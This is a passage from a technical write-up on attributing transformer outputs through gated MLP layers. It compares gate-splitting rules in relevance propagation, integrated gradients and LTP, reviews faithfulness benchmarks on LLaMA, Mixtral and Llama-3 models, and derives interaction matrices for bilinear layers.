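Normalisation causes a more serious problem: scaling the input embeddings by t has almost no effect after the first normalisation step, which divides the scale out. With r = (2, 4) and a typical stabilising constant of 10⁻⁶ inside the square root, the normalised vector has already reached 95% of its final size at t = 0.001. The first of fifty evenly spaced points is t = 0.02, so the approximation misses nearly all of the change in the first layer's gate and value.

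Mehri and colleagues prove a general version of this. With a zero baseline and a fixed number of points, integrated gradients through LayerNorm tends to zero as the constant shrinks. They also measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the output in seven vision transformers, using fifty points. The average gap was 6.2 for integrated gradients, 8.3 for Input×Gradient and 0.0 for LibraGrad with biases included.

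Using more integration points would correct the sum of the attributions, but not the split between gate and value in later layers. At t = 0.1, the residual stream contains a tenth of the token embedding plus nearly the full output of the first layer's MLP. This mixture changes direction as t increases, so the gate and value of a later unit do not grow in proportion, and the argument for splitting relevance equally between them no longer applies. Such mixtures also never occur in normal use, so gradients computed there may be a poor guide to the model's behaviour on real text.

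A baseline other than zero can keep the path closer to real inputs. Edin and colleagues use the embedding of a space for their token scores, and circuit studies often use a reference prompt. The scores then explain the difference between two outputs. In a bilinear unit, each branch receives its Shapley value for that baseline, so changing the reference prompt can shift relevance between the branches.

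Arras and colleagues leave integrated gradients out of their benchmark partly because a user who does not already know the correct explanation has no criterion for choosing the baseline or the number of integration points. Achtibat and colleagues report that the method did not remove the noise from gradients in large transformers.

Starting the path at an internal activation avoids some of these problems. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) moves one MLP activation from its value on a counterfactual prompt to its value on the original prompt, in eight steps, and keeps the others fixed. In Pythia-1b, this method and *RelP* shared 44 of their 50 highest-ranked neurons. This suggests one modified backward pass can often replace the average over a path. However, Pythia's MLPs have no gates, so the comparison does not test the split between gate and value.

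### The running example under four methods

The table gives the scores for x = (1, 2), where h is 1.76 in the SwiGLU unit and 2 in the bilinear unit. The last row shows how much h falls when each input alone is set to zero.

| Method | Gate, value (SwiGLU) | x₁, x₂ (SwiGLU) | Total (SwiGLU) | x₁, x₂ (bilinear) | Total (bilinear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0, 1.76 | 5.28, −3.52 | 1.76 | 6, −4 | 2 |
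| Half-splitting | 0.88, 0.88 | 3.08, −1.32 | 1.76 | 3.5, −1.5 | 2 |
| Input×Gradient | 2.18, 1.76 | 6.38, −2.43 | 3.94 | 7, −3 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.98, 0.78 | 2.83, −1.07 | 1.76 | 3.5, −1.5 | 2 |
| Removing one input | – | 3.22, −0.43 | 2.79 | 4, −1 | 3 |

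## Testing whether the attributions are faithful

In the running SwiGLU example, signal-take-all gives the two inputs scores of 5.28 and −3.52, while half-splitting gives them 3.08 and −1.32. Both pairs add up to 1.76, so conservation cannot show which is better. A method can also do well in faithfulness tests without conserving relevance. AttnLRP loses some relevance at each softmax, but in the tests that Achtibat and colleagues ran on LLaMA 2, it did better than CP-LRP, which treats attention weights as constants and preserves the total apart from biases.

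To test faithfulness, we have to change the model's inputs or components and compare the effect on its output with the attribution scores. There are several ways to do this, and the propagation rule that performs best can depend on which one we use.

### Removal curves

The most common test removes tokens in order of relevance. Achtibat and colleagues replace the embedding of one token after another with zeros and record the output's logit, its raw score before the final softmax, after each step. As in the MambaLRP tests, the score is the area between the curves for the two orders of removal:

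score = average logit (least relevant first) − average logit (most relevant first)

A random order scores about zero.

This test uses only the ranking of the tokens by relevance. In the running example, R₁ − R₂ = 5·(1 − α)·R_h, so x₁ ranks above x₂ for every α below 1. Removing x₁ first takes the output from 1.76 to −1.46 to 0, while removing x₂ first takes it from 1.76 to 2.19 to 0. Every rule with α below 1 therefore scores 1.22, even though the relevance of x₂ is positive under some of these rules and negative under others.

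The gate rule affects the test result only when it changes how the inputs are ranked. Suppose the value weights are (3, 0), so that x₂ acts only through the gate, and a third input, x₃, adds 1 directly to the output. Half-splitting assigns the three inputs relevances of 3.96, 1.32 and 1. Signal-take-all assigns them 5.28, 0 and 1, which reverses the order of x₂ and x₃.

| Rule | Output, most relevant first | Output, least relevant first | Score |
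|---|---|---|---|
| Half-splitting | 6.28, 1, 1, 0 | 6.28, 5.28, 2.19, 0 | 1.37 |
| Signal-take-all | 6.28, 1, 0, 0 | 6.28, 3.19, 2.19, 0 | 1.10 |

Half-splitting has the higher score, but signal-take-all does better when the most relevant inputs are removed first. Removing x₁ sets the value branch to zero, so removing x₂ afterwards has no effect. A test that used only this curve would therefore favour signal-take-all, even though it assigns no relevance to the gate.

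A sequence with many zero embeddings is also unlike anything the model saw in training, so part of the change in the output may come from the unusual input rather than the missing information. The result also depends on which value replaces the embeddings. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge both problems and use the area between two curves because it is less sensitive to them. Zero is also the baseline in their Shapley proof of half-splitting, so this test may favour that rule slightly. This bias is probably weak in deeper layers, because attention soon brings information from other tokens to the empty position and the gates there are no longer zero.

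### Single removals, patching and known evidence

Leave-one-out keeps the input closer to normal text, because only one token is missing at a time, but it misses redundant evidence. If two words both show that a review is positive, removing either may have little effect. Leave-one-out and removal curves can also rank methods differently. On short film reviews, You and colleagues found that CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out, while AttnLRP had slightly better removal curves.

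Zero ablation applies the same idea to internal components by setting the output of an attention head or hidden unit to zero. If that output is normally far from zero, the later layers receive a combination of activations that never occurs in ordinary use.

Activation patching avoids this by replacing the component's activation with the one it has on another prompt, such as the same sentence with a different name. The result describes the difference between the two prompts, so it depends on the choice of the second prompt. Activation patching is also slow because each component needs its own forward pass. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, Jantsch and colleagues found that it took 5,371 seconds, compared with 129 seconds for their own backward method.

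Ordinary gradients do better when a test patches one small component, and halved gradients do better when it removes many tokens together. A rule can therefore do well in one test and poorly in another even if both tests are done correctly.

Another approach uses tasks where the relevant evidence is known. In SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset, annotations mark the answer within a passage. Achtibat and colleagues check how often the most relevant token lies inside the answer (top-1 accuracy) and how well the tokens with positive relevance overlap with it. This assumes that the model uses only the marked words, which they admit is not entirely accurate. A model may need other words in the passage to decide which of several numbers answers the question, and a faithful explanation would then give those words relevance too.

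### AttnLRP on LLaMA 2 and Mixtral

Achtibat and colleagues tested LLaMA 2-7b, which has SwiGLU layers, on 4,000 samples each of film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia text. For the reviews, they added a classification layer and trained only that layer. For Wikipedia, they explained the next-word prediction after 512 tokens. They also tested Mixtral 8x7b, whose experts are SwiGLU layers, on SQuAD questions that it answered correctly.

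The first two columns give the area between removal curves, with standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05 for IMDB and 0.12 to 0.15 for Wikipedia. The last two give results on SQuAD.

| Method | LLaMA 2, IMDB | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, top-1 accuracy | Mixtral, overlap with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
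| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

AttnLRP leads in every column except the last. AtMan suppresses attention to one token at a time. Its attributions overlap better with the answers, but it does poorly on the removal curves for film reviews. Input×Gradient is barely better than random on LLaMA 2, but it finds the answer in more than half of the Mixtral cases.

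The result for integrated gradients may understate how well that method performs. Achtibat and colleagues used 20 points on the path, which is too few in a network with normalisation layers if the path starts at zero.

Gradient-weighted attention rollout comes close to AttnLRP on Wikipedia and in top-1 accuracy on Mixtral. Rollout multiplies together attention maps weighted by their gradients and has no relevance rule for MLPs. A method can therefore locate important tokens fairly well without dividing relevance inside a gated layer, so token-level tests are a rather indirect way to judge a gate rule.

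### How much of the gain comes from the gate

On Mixtral, AttnLRP's top-1 accuracy is 0.96, compared with 0.50 for CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues call this a 46% improvement, meaning 46 percentage points. But the two methods differ in how they handle attention, the gated MLPs and the routing to experts. The original CP-LRP had no rules for gates or routers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended it by treating both as constants, which at the gate is the signal-take-all rule.

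They then replaced the CP-LRP rules with AttnLRP rules one group at a time:

| Rules in use | LLaMA 2, IMDB | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP everywhere | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| Also in gated MLPs | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| Also in routing | – | – | 0.96 |

The second and third rows differ only in how they treat the gate, which changes from signal-take-all to half-splitting with the identity rule. On LLaMA 2, this change raises the score by 20% for film reviews and 15% for Wikipedia. These increases are several times the standard errors of the complete methods, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain them. The change accounts for 53% of AttnLRP's total gain on film reviews and 47% on Wikipedia.

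For Mixtral, the gate contributes only 8 of the 46 percentage points, compared with 20 from attention and 18 from routing. It also contributes only 0.04 of the 0.32 gain in overlap with the answer. The headline result on Mixtral is therefore weak evidence about gated MLPs, and the smaller improvement on LLaMA 2 is much better evidence.

Changing the gate rule before the attention rules could alter how much each change contributes, because relevance passes through both kinds of layer many times. Achtibat and colleagues report only one order and no values of α between 0 and 0.5. But their comparison directly tests which gate rule works better with AttnLRP's attention rules, and it favours half-splitting.

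### Subject–verb agreement

The 2025 benchmark by Arras and colleagues uses grammar to establish which word an explanation should identify. A language model is given the start of a Wikipedia sentence and must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. The subject determines the correct form, but at least one noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb. For example, in "The keys to the cabinet are", an explanation of "are" should point to "keys", not "cabinet".

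The attributions explain the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, so they show what favours one form over the other. The benchmark has about 28,600 sentences for Llama-3.2, with 11 tokens on average before the verb. A language parser identified the subjects, which introduces a few errors.

The table shows how often the subject includes one of the two most relevant tokens, among sentences the model completed correctly. Here, LRP freezes the attention weights and uses signal-take-all for products.

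| Model | MLP | LRP | AttnLRP | Input×Gradient | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Ungated | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.292 | – |
| BERT-large | Ungated | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.212 | – |
| GPT-2 small | Ungated | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.262 | 0.867 |
| GPT-2 XL | Ungated | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.321 | 0.885 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Gated | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.365 | 0.690 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Gated | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.377 | 0.614 |

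Random scores would reach 0.08 for BERT, 0.28 for GPT-2 and 0.24 for Llama.

AttnLRP's lead over LRP is largest in the gated Llama models, at 0.19 and 0.14. In BERT it is 0.09 and 0.08, and in GPT-2 AttnLRP is slightly worse. We would expect this if half-splitting helped at the gate, because only the Llama models have gates. But the attention rules alone have effects of opposite sign in BERT and GPT-2, so they could also explain the larger gain in Llama. Arras and colleagues say they do not yet understand the differences between model families.

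ALTI-Logit, which does not pass relevance backward through MLPs, is the best method on GPT-2 but does worse than both versions of LRP on the larger Llama model. Ignoring MLP internals seems to reduce faithfulness more in Llama than in GPT-2, although the gate is only one of several differences between the architectures.

Results on this benchmark also depend on the choice of measure. One measure counts a token as correct if its relevance is positive inside the subject and zero or negative outside it. On this measure, AttnLRP scores 0.38 on Llama-3.2-1B, while random relevance scores get 0.50. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure is based on a wrong assumption, because relevance doesn't have to change sign at the edge of the subject.

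### A method with adjustable gate weights

The most detailed evidence on the gate comes from a method that treats the gate's share of the relevance as an adjustable setting. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues presented it at ICML in *Dual Path Attribution*. The current version of the work calls the method Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP).

LTP starts from the output vector of the word being explained. The dot product of this vector with the model's final state is the word's logit. LTP carries this target vector backward and calculates an "effective target" for each layer. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the effective target at that point, so a single backward pass scores all tokens, attention heads and hidden units.

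For one hidden unit with output weights w_D, let λ = w_D·t be the effect of the unit's output on the target t. The unit adds the following vector to the target:

μ_up·SiLU(g)·λ·w_u + μ_gate·σ(g)·u·λ·w_g, where μ_up + μ_gate = 1

Here w_u and w_g are the unit's value and gate weights, multiplied by the fixed factors of the normalisation step. The first term freezes the gate, and the second freezes the value branch and the sigmoid inside SiLU.

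In the running example with λ = 1, the value path gives (5.28, −1.76) and the gate path gives (0.88, 0.44). Weighting them equally gives an effective target of (3.08, −0.66). Multiplying this by x = (1, 2) gives 3.08 and −1.32, the same scores as half-splitting. In general, μ_gate is the gate's share α, so signal-take-all corresponds to μ_gate = 0.

The formula in the main text of Jantsch and colleagues omits the factor u from the gate path, but the derivation in their appendix includes it. The omission makes no difference in the running example, where u is 1. With value weights of (3, 0), u is 3 and h is 5.28. Equal weights with the correct formula then distribute all 5.28, while the shorter formula distributes only 3.52. Anyone implementing LTP should use the appendix version.

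The attention layers have adjustable weights for queries, keys and values, which also add up to one. The defaults are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the same shares that AttnLRP's halving rules produce. LTP's softmax rule also comes from AttnLRP, so with the default settings LTP appears to be AttnLRP in another form. Jantsch and colleagues do not include AttnLRP or any other version of LRP among their baselines, so they compare these rules only with other kinds of method.

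### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

Jantsch and colleagues set the embeddings of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and measure how much of the correct answer's probability remains (disruption). They also keep only the highest-ranked tokens and set the others to zero (recovery). The total score is the area under the recovery curve minus the area under the disruption curve, so higher is better. They test on Known 1000 (factual statements to complete), SQuAD v2 and IMDb reviews.

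| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Input×Gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

LTP has the best total on all three datasets. Its lead over average attention is small on SQuAD, where the answer is in one place, and large on film reviews, where many words contribute. The paper's explanation is that including gates and attention scores lets LTP collect evidence spread over many tokens.

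The reported ordering is the same for other models, with exceptions. Average attention does better on film reviews with Llama-2-7B (31.85 compared with 26.32), and another method, DePass, does better on Known 1000 with Qwen3-4B (20.50 compared with 15.83).

LTP doesn't conserve relevance well. On 200 examples from Known 1000, the normalised gap between its scores and the target logit was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for Input×Gradient. The softmax rule causes this gap because its bias absorbs about 2.3% of the relevance at each layer.

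A further test ranks attention heads and MLP hidden units, then removes or keeps them in the same way. On Known 1000, LTP scores 123.50, compared with 81.39 for attribution patching. On indirect object identification (IOI), where the model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, LTP scores 86.87, slightly less than the 92.92 from ranking attention heads by the size of their activations.

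Totals can exceed 100 because some components make the correct answer less likely. If few of these are kept, the answer can become more likely than it was in the complete model. In one part of the IOI curve, its probability rises above 140% of the original. A high total therefore shows that a method separates helpful components from harmful ones, but not that the selected components reproduce the whole model's behaviour.

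### Changing only the gate weight

Jantsch and colleagues also vary how they split the weight between the value paths, which they call content, and the gate, query and key paths, which they call control. In the joint version, the MLP and attention splits change together. On Known 1000, token scores are best with 50–70% of the weight on content, while component scores are best with about 20%.

It would be a mistake to read these figures as the best split inside an MLP, since attention changes at the same time. An appendix gives results for Llama-3.1-8B in which only the MLP weights change and attention keeps its default weights. The table sets these beside the joint results, with the share of the gate (or of all control paths) in the first column:

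| Share of gate or control | Tokens on IMDb, MLP only | Tokens on IMDb, joint | Components on IOI, MLP only | Components on IOI, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.15 | 27.44 | 45.04 | 30.04 |
| 0.1 | 29.56 | 27.72 | – | – |
| 0.3 | – | – | 56.83 | 40.42 |
| 0.4 | 36.93 | 37.64 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 38.26 | 38.26 | 87.74 | 87.74 |
| 0.6 | 38.88 | 36.78 | – | – |
| 0.7 | – | – | 132.52 | 113.53 |
| 0.8 | 38.06 | 24.80 | 148.56 | 112.95 |
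| 0.9 | – | – | 153.37 | 99.70 |
| 1 | 32.42 | 6.54 | 144.35 | 84.10 |

Signal-take-all has the lowest score in both MLP-only columns. Compared with it, half-splitting raises the token score by 46% and nearly doubles the component score. Even the opposite extreme, which assigns no relevance to the value branch, scores higher than signal-take-all.

For tokens, the best gate share is about 0.6, but the curve is almost flat between 0.5 and 0.8. Different ways of grouping the factors of a SwiGLU unit give shares of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which all fall in this range. The grouping therefore seems to matter little for finding important tokens in film reviews, although it can change the sign of individual scores.

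The MLP's gate share strongly affects the component score, which is 87.74 with an equal split, 132.52 with a gate share of 0.7, and highest at 0.9. When only the attention weights vary, the component score is highest with equal weights and falls to 54.07 if the value path receives nothing. The joint results obscure the effect of the gate share because their peak is a compromise between the best settings for attention and the MLP. On film reviews, changing attention alone lowers the score to 6.78, so attention accounts for almost all of the joint drop to 6.54.

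Jantsch and colleagues don't explain in detail why component scores favour the gate. Part of the reason may be that the total increases when a ranking separates helpful components from harmful ones. A gate share of 0.9 produces an average recovery of at least 153% of the original probability, which is further from the model's normal behaviour than the result for half-splitting. It remains unclear whether that ranking is more faithful or only better at finding components that boost the answer.

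Another test compared LTP with exact activation patching on 200 IOI prompts, across all 1,024 attention heads. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80, 14 of the 20 strongest heads were the same under both, and the signs agreed for every head with a real causal effect. The test did not include MLP hidden units or vary the gate weight, so it does not show whether a weight of 0.5 or 0.9 is better.

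Other reasons for caution are that the results come from a single run without error estimates and that both tests use zero ablation. The balanced score for film reviews also differs for the same model, at 38.26 in the weight sweep and 30.17 in the main comparison, so it is safer to compare scores only within the sweep.

### Circuits of neurons

Circuit studies use attributions to find the few hidden units, or neurons, that produce a behaviour. Many of them now use RelP, the method by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues that replaces the ordinary gradient in attribution patching with LRP coefficients. The rules they used differ between models:

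| Rule | GPT-2 and Pythia | Qwen2 and Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant denominator in normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Identity rule for activation functions | Yes | Yes |
| Epsilon rule with ε = 0 for linear layers | Yes | Yes |
| Half-splitting at the gate | No | Yes |
| Special rule for attention | No | No |

GPT-2 and Pythia have no gates, so half-splitting does not apply to them. Any advantage of RelP in these models must come from normalisation and activation functions, and is not evidence about gated products. Even in Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which have gates, the results do not isolate the effect of the gate rule.

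*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* uses RelP to find the neurons behind subject–verb agreement in Pythia, an ungated model. It treats the scores as hypotheses and tests them by intervention. For example, it changes a neuron's activation and measures the effect on the output, then repeats this while holding one attention head's value input fixed. If the effect shrinks, the neuron acts partly through that head. This is a stronger test than a removal curve because it checks the route of an effect as well as its size.

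Arora and colleagues, *ADAG* and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* all use half-splitting to find circuits, which shows that the rule is practical but not that other gate shares would do worse. Given the component results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of these studies would be worth repeating with a gate share of 0.7 or 0.9.

### What a decisive test needs

A decisive test must change only the gate rule and keep the model, prompts and attention rule the same. The gate step on LLaMA 2 and the MLP-only weight sweep on Llama-3.1-8B both do this, and half-splitting does better than signal-take-all in each. However, they cover only two closely related models and always remove information by setting it to zero. A repeat should include other model families, use at least one replacement other than zero, such as the embedding of a neutral word, and report standard errors.

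The candidates should include gate shares of 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1, as well as the share that integrated gradients assigns within each hidden unit. Only the backward pass changes, so adding another share takes little compute compared with the forward passes needed to evaluate it. For component scores, the test should also include the ordinary gradient, which may be the best estimate of the effect of patching one small component. The gradient gives both branches their full weight, so a sweep in which the weights add up to one leaves it out.

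The measurements should cover the size and sign of each effect as well as the ranking. For a sample of hidden units, one could patch in activations from a second prompt and compare the change in the logit with the change each rule predicts. In the running example, this comparison would distinguish a relevance of −3.52 from one of −1.32, which a removal curve cannot do.

Natural text rarely shows which branch carried a piece of information, so the test also needs a task where this is known. One could train a small SwiGLU model with one feature that can reach the output only through the gate and another only through the value branch. The LSTM experiments with arithmetic and the moneybag came close to this test, but they used sigmoid gates and compared the rules on separate tasks, each suited to a different rule. With both features in the same SwiGLU layer, a single rule would have to score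 both correctly.

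## Reading interactions from the weights of a bilinear layer

Relevance methods explain one output for one input, because the gate and the value change with every token. If the gate has no activation function, we can work out from the weights alone how the layer combines input features, and the result holds for every input.

### From a product to a quadratic form

In the bilinear version of the running example, the hidden unit is (x₁ + 0.5x₂)·(3x₁ − x₂). Multiplying this out gives

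h = 3x₁² + 0.5x₁x₂ − 0.5x₂²

Every term is a product of two inputs, or of one input with itself, so h is a quadratic form. We can write it with a matrix:

h = xᵀBx, where B = [[3, 0.25], [0.25, −0.5]]

The diagonal of B holds the weights of the squares, and the two off-diagonal entries each hold half the weight of x₁x₂. At x = (1, 2) the three terms are 3, 1 and −2, which add up to 2, as before. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) calls B an interaction matrix because it defines how each pair of inputs interacts for a given output.

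A full layer has many hidden units, each with its own matrix B_j. The output projection adds them up, so output k has the interaction matrix

B_k = Σ_j W_d,kj · B_j

Stacking these matrices, one for each output, gives a third-order tensor with one index for the output and two for the inputs. In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) proposed using this tensor to study language models. He showed that each output of a bilinear layer is a sum of pairwise interactions between inputs, whereas in an ordinary MLP the effect of one input can depend on all the others.

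The full tensor is too large to be practical. For a model the size of LLaMA-3-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, it has about 69 billion entries per layer (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026, *Tensor Methods for Language Models*). The matrix for a single output has only about 17 million entries, and we can compute it directly from the three weight matrices.

### Why only the symmetric part matters

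Multiplying each gate weight by each value weight gives a slightly different matrix:

M = w_g w_uᵀ = [[3, −1], [1.5, −0.5]]

The entry −1 multiplies x₁ from the gate and x₂ from the value, while 1.5 multiplies x₂ from the gate and x₁ from the value. Both products are x₁x₂, so only the sum of the entries, 0.5, affects the output.

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(M + Mᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, ½(M − Mᵀ). Here the symmetric part is B, and the antisymmetric part is A = [[0, −1.25], [1.25, 0]]. A number equals its own transpose, so

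xᵀAx = (xᵀAx)ᵀ = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx

The antisymmetric part A of M contributes nothing for any x, because xᵀAx equals its own negative and must therefore be zero. Swapping the gate and value branches transposes M, which reverses the sign of A but leaves the symmetric part B unchanged.

### Eigenvectors for an output direction

A matrix with millions of entries is still hard to interpret. Pearce and colleagues simplify it in four steps:

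1. Choose an output direction t, such as a word's output vector, also called its unembedding vector.
2. Add up the output matrices with the coordinates of t as weights, Q = Σ_k t_k·B_k. The layer's output in direction t is then xᵀQx.
3. Find the eigenvectors v_i and eigenvalues λ_i of Q. Because Q is symmetric, the eigenvalues are real and the eigenvectors can be chosen perpendicular to one another.
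4. Write the output as a sum with one term for each eigenvector:

xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i·(v_i·x)²

Each term is an eigenvalue times a squared projection, with no products between different eigenvectors. In the running example, which has a single output, Q = B:

| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector | Projection of x = (1, 2) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.02 | (0.997, 0.071) | 1.14 | 3.92 |
| −0.52 | (−0.071, 0.997) | 1.92 | −1.92 |

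The contributions add up to 2. An eigenvector can only raise the output if its eigenvalue is positive, and only lower it if its eigenvalue is negative. The eigenvector's sign is arbitrary because the projection is squared. When an eigenvector has both positive and negative entries, an input that matches only one of the two groups gives a large contribution, but if an input matches both, the two parts cancel. Pearce and colleagues compare this to XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

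The choice of t affects what the eigenvectors describe. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier version of the work, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) first used the unembedding vector of "swim" as t and found grammatical patterns that would suit any verb. They then subtracted the average vector of several other verbs to isolate what favours "swim" in particular.

Keeping only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues gives the best approximation of Q for a given number of terms, but not necessarily of the output on a particular input. In the example, the second eigenvalue is only a sixth the size of the first, yet dropping it changes the output from 2 to 3.92, because x lies mostly along the second eigenvector.

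The eigenvalues also depend on how we scale the inputs. If we halve x₂ and double its weights, the function stays the same, but B becomes [[3, 0.5], [0.5, −2]] and the eigenvalues become 3.05 and −2.05. The same choice arises in transformers, where we can treat the learned normalisation weights as part of either x or the matrix.

The eigenvectors also have to be perpendicular, but the features a model uses may not be. Suppose a layer computes (f₁·x)² + (f₂·x)², where f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The eigenvectors point along f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, so neither matches a feature. Pearce and colleagues expect this mismatch to matter most when many eigenvalues are large, and they warn that even a leading eigenvector may combine several meanings.

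If no output direction is known in advance, one can flatten the tensor into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs. A singular value decomposition of this matrix then gives the most important output directions, each with its own interaction matrix. This approach requires the most computation because it uses the whole tensor.

### Interactions between dictionary features

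Single coordinates of x rarely have a clear meaning. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. If x = Σ_a z_a·f_a, where f_a is a dictionary feature and z_a is its strength, then

xᵀQx = Σ_a Σ_b z_a·z_b·(f_aᵀQf_b)

The number f_aᵀQf_b is the interaction between features a and b. The only approximation in this change of basis is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which we can include as one more feature.

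Suppose the dictionary for the running example contains the features (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the autoencoder reconstructs x = (1, 2) as their sum. The first feature interacts with itself at strength 3, the second with itself at −0.5, and the two with each other at −0.25. The interaction between the two features counts twice, once for each order, so the output is 3 − 0.5 + 2(−0.25) = 2.

For an output feature from a sparse autoencoder, Pearce and colleagues use the feature's encoder direction as t, because the encoder determines how strongly the feature is active. Dictionaries usually have more features than x has coordinates, so the full table of interactions is even larger than the original tensor. But few entries matter for any one input. Their autoencoders allow 30 active features at a time, so there are at most 465 different pairs, including each feature paired with itself.

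The same formula works for any way of writing x as a sum. In a one-layer transformer without normalisation, the MLP's input is the token's embedding plus the outputs of the attention heads. Sharkey expands the bilinear layer into four kinds of term, depending on whether each branch receives the embedding or a head's output. For a given head, the two mixed terms multiply the same pair of vectors, so the symmetric matrix combines them into one interaction between the token and the head.

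### The link to relevance propagation

The interaction matrix also gives a new way to compare the product rules. The derivation that follows is original. Each entry of M contributes x_i·M_ij·x_j to the output, with x_i in the gate and x_j in the value. At x = (1, 2), the contributions are:

| | Value from x₁ | Value from x₂ | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate from x₁ | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Gate from x₂ | 3 | −2 | 1 |
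| Column total | 6 | −4 | 2 |

Signal-take-all assigns each product to the input in the value branch, so its scores are the column totals, 6 and −4. If we call the other branch the value, the scores are the row totals, 1 and 1. The function is the same, but the score for x₂ has changed from negative to positive.

Half-splitting gives half of each product to each of its two inputs. Its scores are the averages of the row and column totals, 3.5 and −1.5. Averaging M with its transpose gives B, so these scores are

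R_i = x_i·(Bx)_i

Since Bx = (3.5, −0.75), this gives 1·3.5 = 3.5 and 2·(−0.75) = −1.5. The gradient of xᵀBx is 2Bx, so Input×Gradient gives twice these values, 7 and −3.

For any gate share α, the relevance is

R_i = x_i·(Bx)_i + (2α − 1)·x_i·(Ax)_i

In the example, the second term is −2.5·(2α − 1) for x₁ and 2.5·(2α − 1) for x₂. It depends on A, which never affects the output. Setting α = 0.5 removes this term for every input, and no other fixed share does unless the gate and value weights are parallel, which makes A zero. For a whole layer, half-splitting gives the scores x_i·(Qx)_i for direction t when the output projection uses the epsilon rule with ε = 0.

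A rule could also make α depend on the two factors. The absolute-value rule does this, and its results do not depend on which branch we call the gate, but they do depend on the scale of the weights. Half-splitting is the only rule using just the values of g and u that avoids both dependencies. If we halve the gate weights in the example and double the value weights, the function is unchanged, but (g, u) goes from (2, 1) to (1, 2). If scale does not matter, the gate's share α stays the same. If the names of the branches do not matter either, the factor equal to 2 must receive the same share in both cases, which is α when it is the gate and 1 − α when it is the value. So α = 1 − α, and α must be 0.5. The argument works for any nonzero g and u if we multiply the gate weights by u/g and the value weights by g/u.

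We can also rewrite the unit as a difference of two squares:

g·u = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)²

This is a bilinear layer with two hidden units, each with the same projection in both branches. Every choice of α now gives 3.5 and −1.5, so signal-take-all agrees with half-splitting when we write the layer this way, but not when we write it as g·u. Writing the output as a sum over eigenvectors also removes the dependence on α, because each term is again a square.

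This is a strong argument for half-splitting in bilinear layers. Arras and colleagues justified signal-take-all on the grounds that gates control information, but nothing in a bilinear layer marks either branch as the gate. In SwiGLU, the activation function distinguishes the branches, so symmetry does not determine α, and other arguments and faithfulness tests are needed to choose it.

### Which pairs interact

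Half-splitting turns the interaction matrix into one score per input by adding up each row of the symmetric table:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | −2 | −1.5 |

The row totals no longer show which inputs acted together. Consider two bilinear layers with four inputs:

y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

y′ = x₁x₃ + x₂x₄

When all four inputs equal 1, both outputs are 2, and half-splitting gives every input a relevance of 0.5 in both layers. But removing x₁ and x₂ together lowers y to 1 and y′ to 0. The two layers have different interaction matrices, which predict both results exactly. To find the output after removing any set of inputs, we delete their rows and columns from the table and add up the remaining entries. In the running example, removing x₁ leaves only the entry −2, so the output falls from 2 to −2.

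A product such as x₁x₂ works like a logical AND, because neither input has an effect alone. Its interaction matrix has eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.5. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the two eigenvectors contribute 0.25 and −0.25, which cancel. When both inputs are 1, they contribute 1 and 0. Pearce and colleagues found an interaction of this kind between negation and sentiment in a small language model.

The matrix also applies to inputs that nobody has tried, whereas relevance scores describe only the input they were computed from. However, the weights alone do not show how often two features occur together, and a large interaction has no practical effect if its features never do. Sharkey therefore suggests starting with pairs that are often active together.

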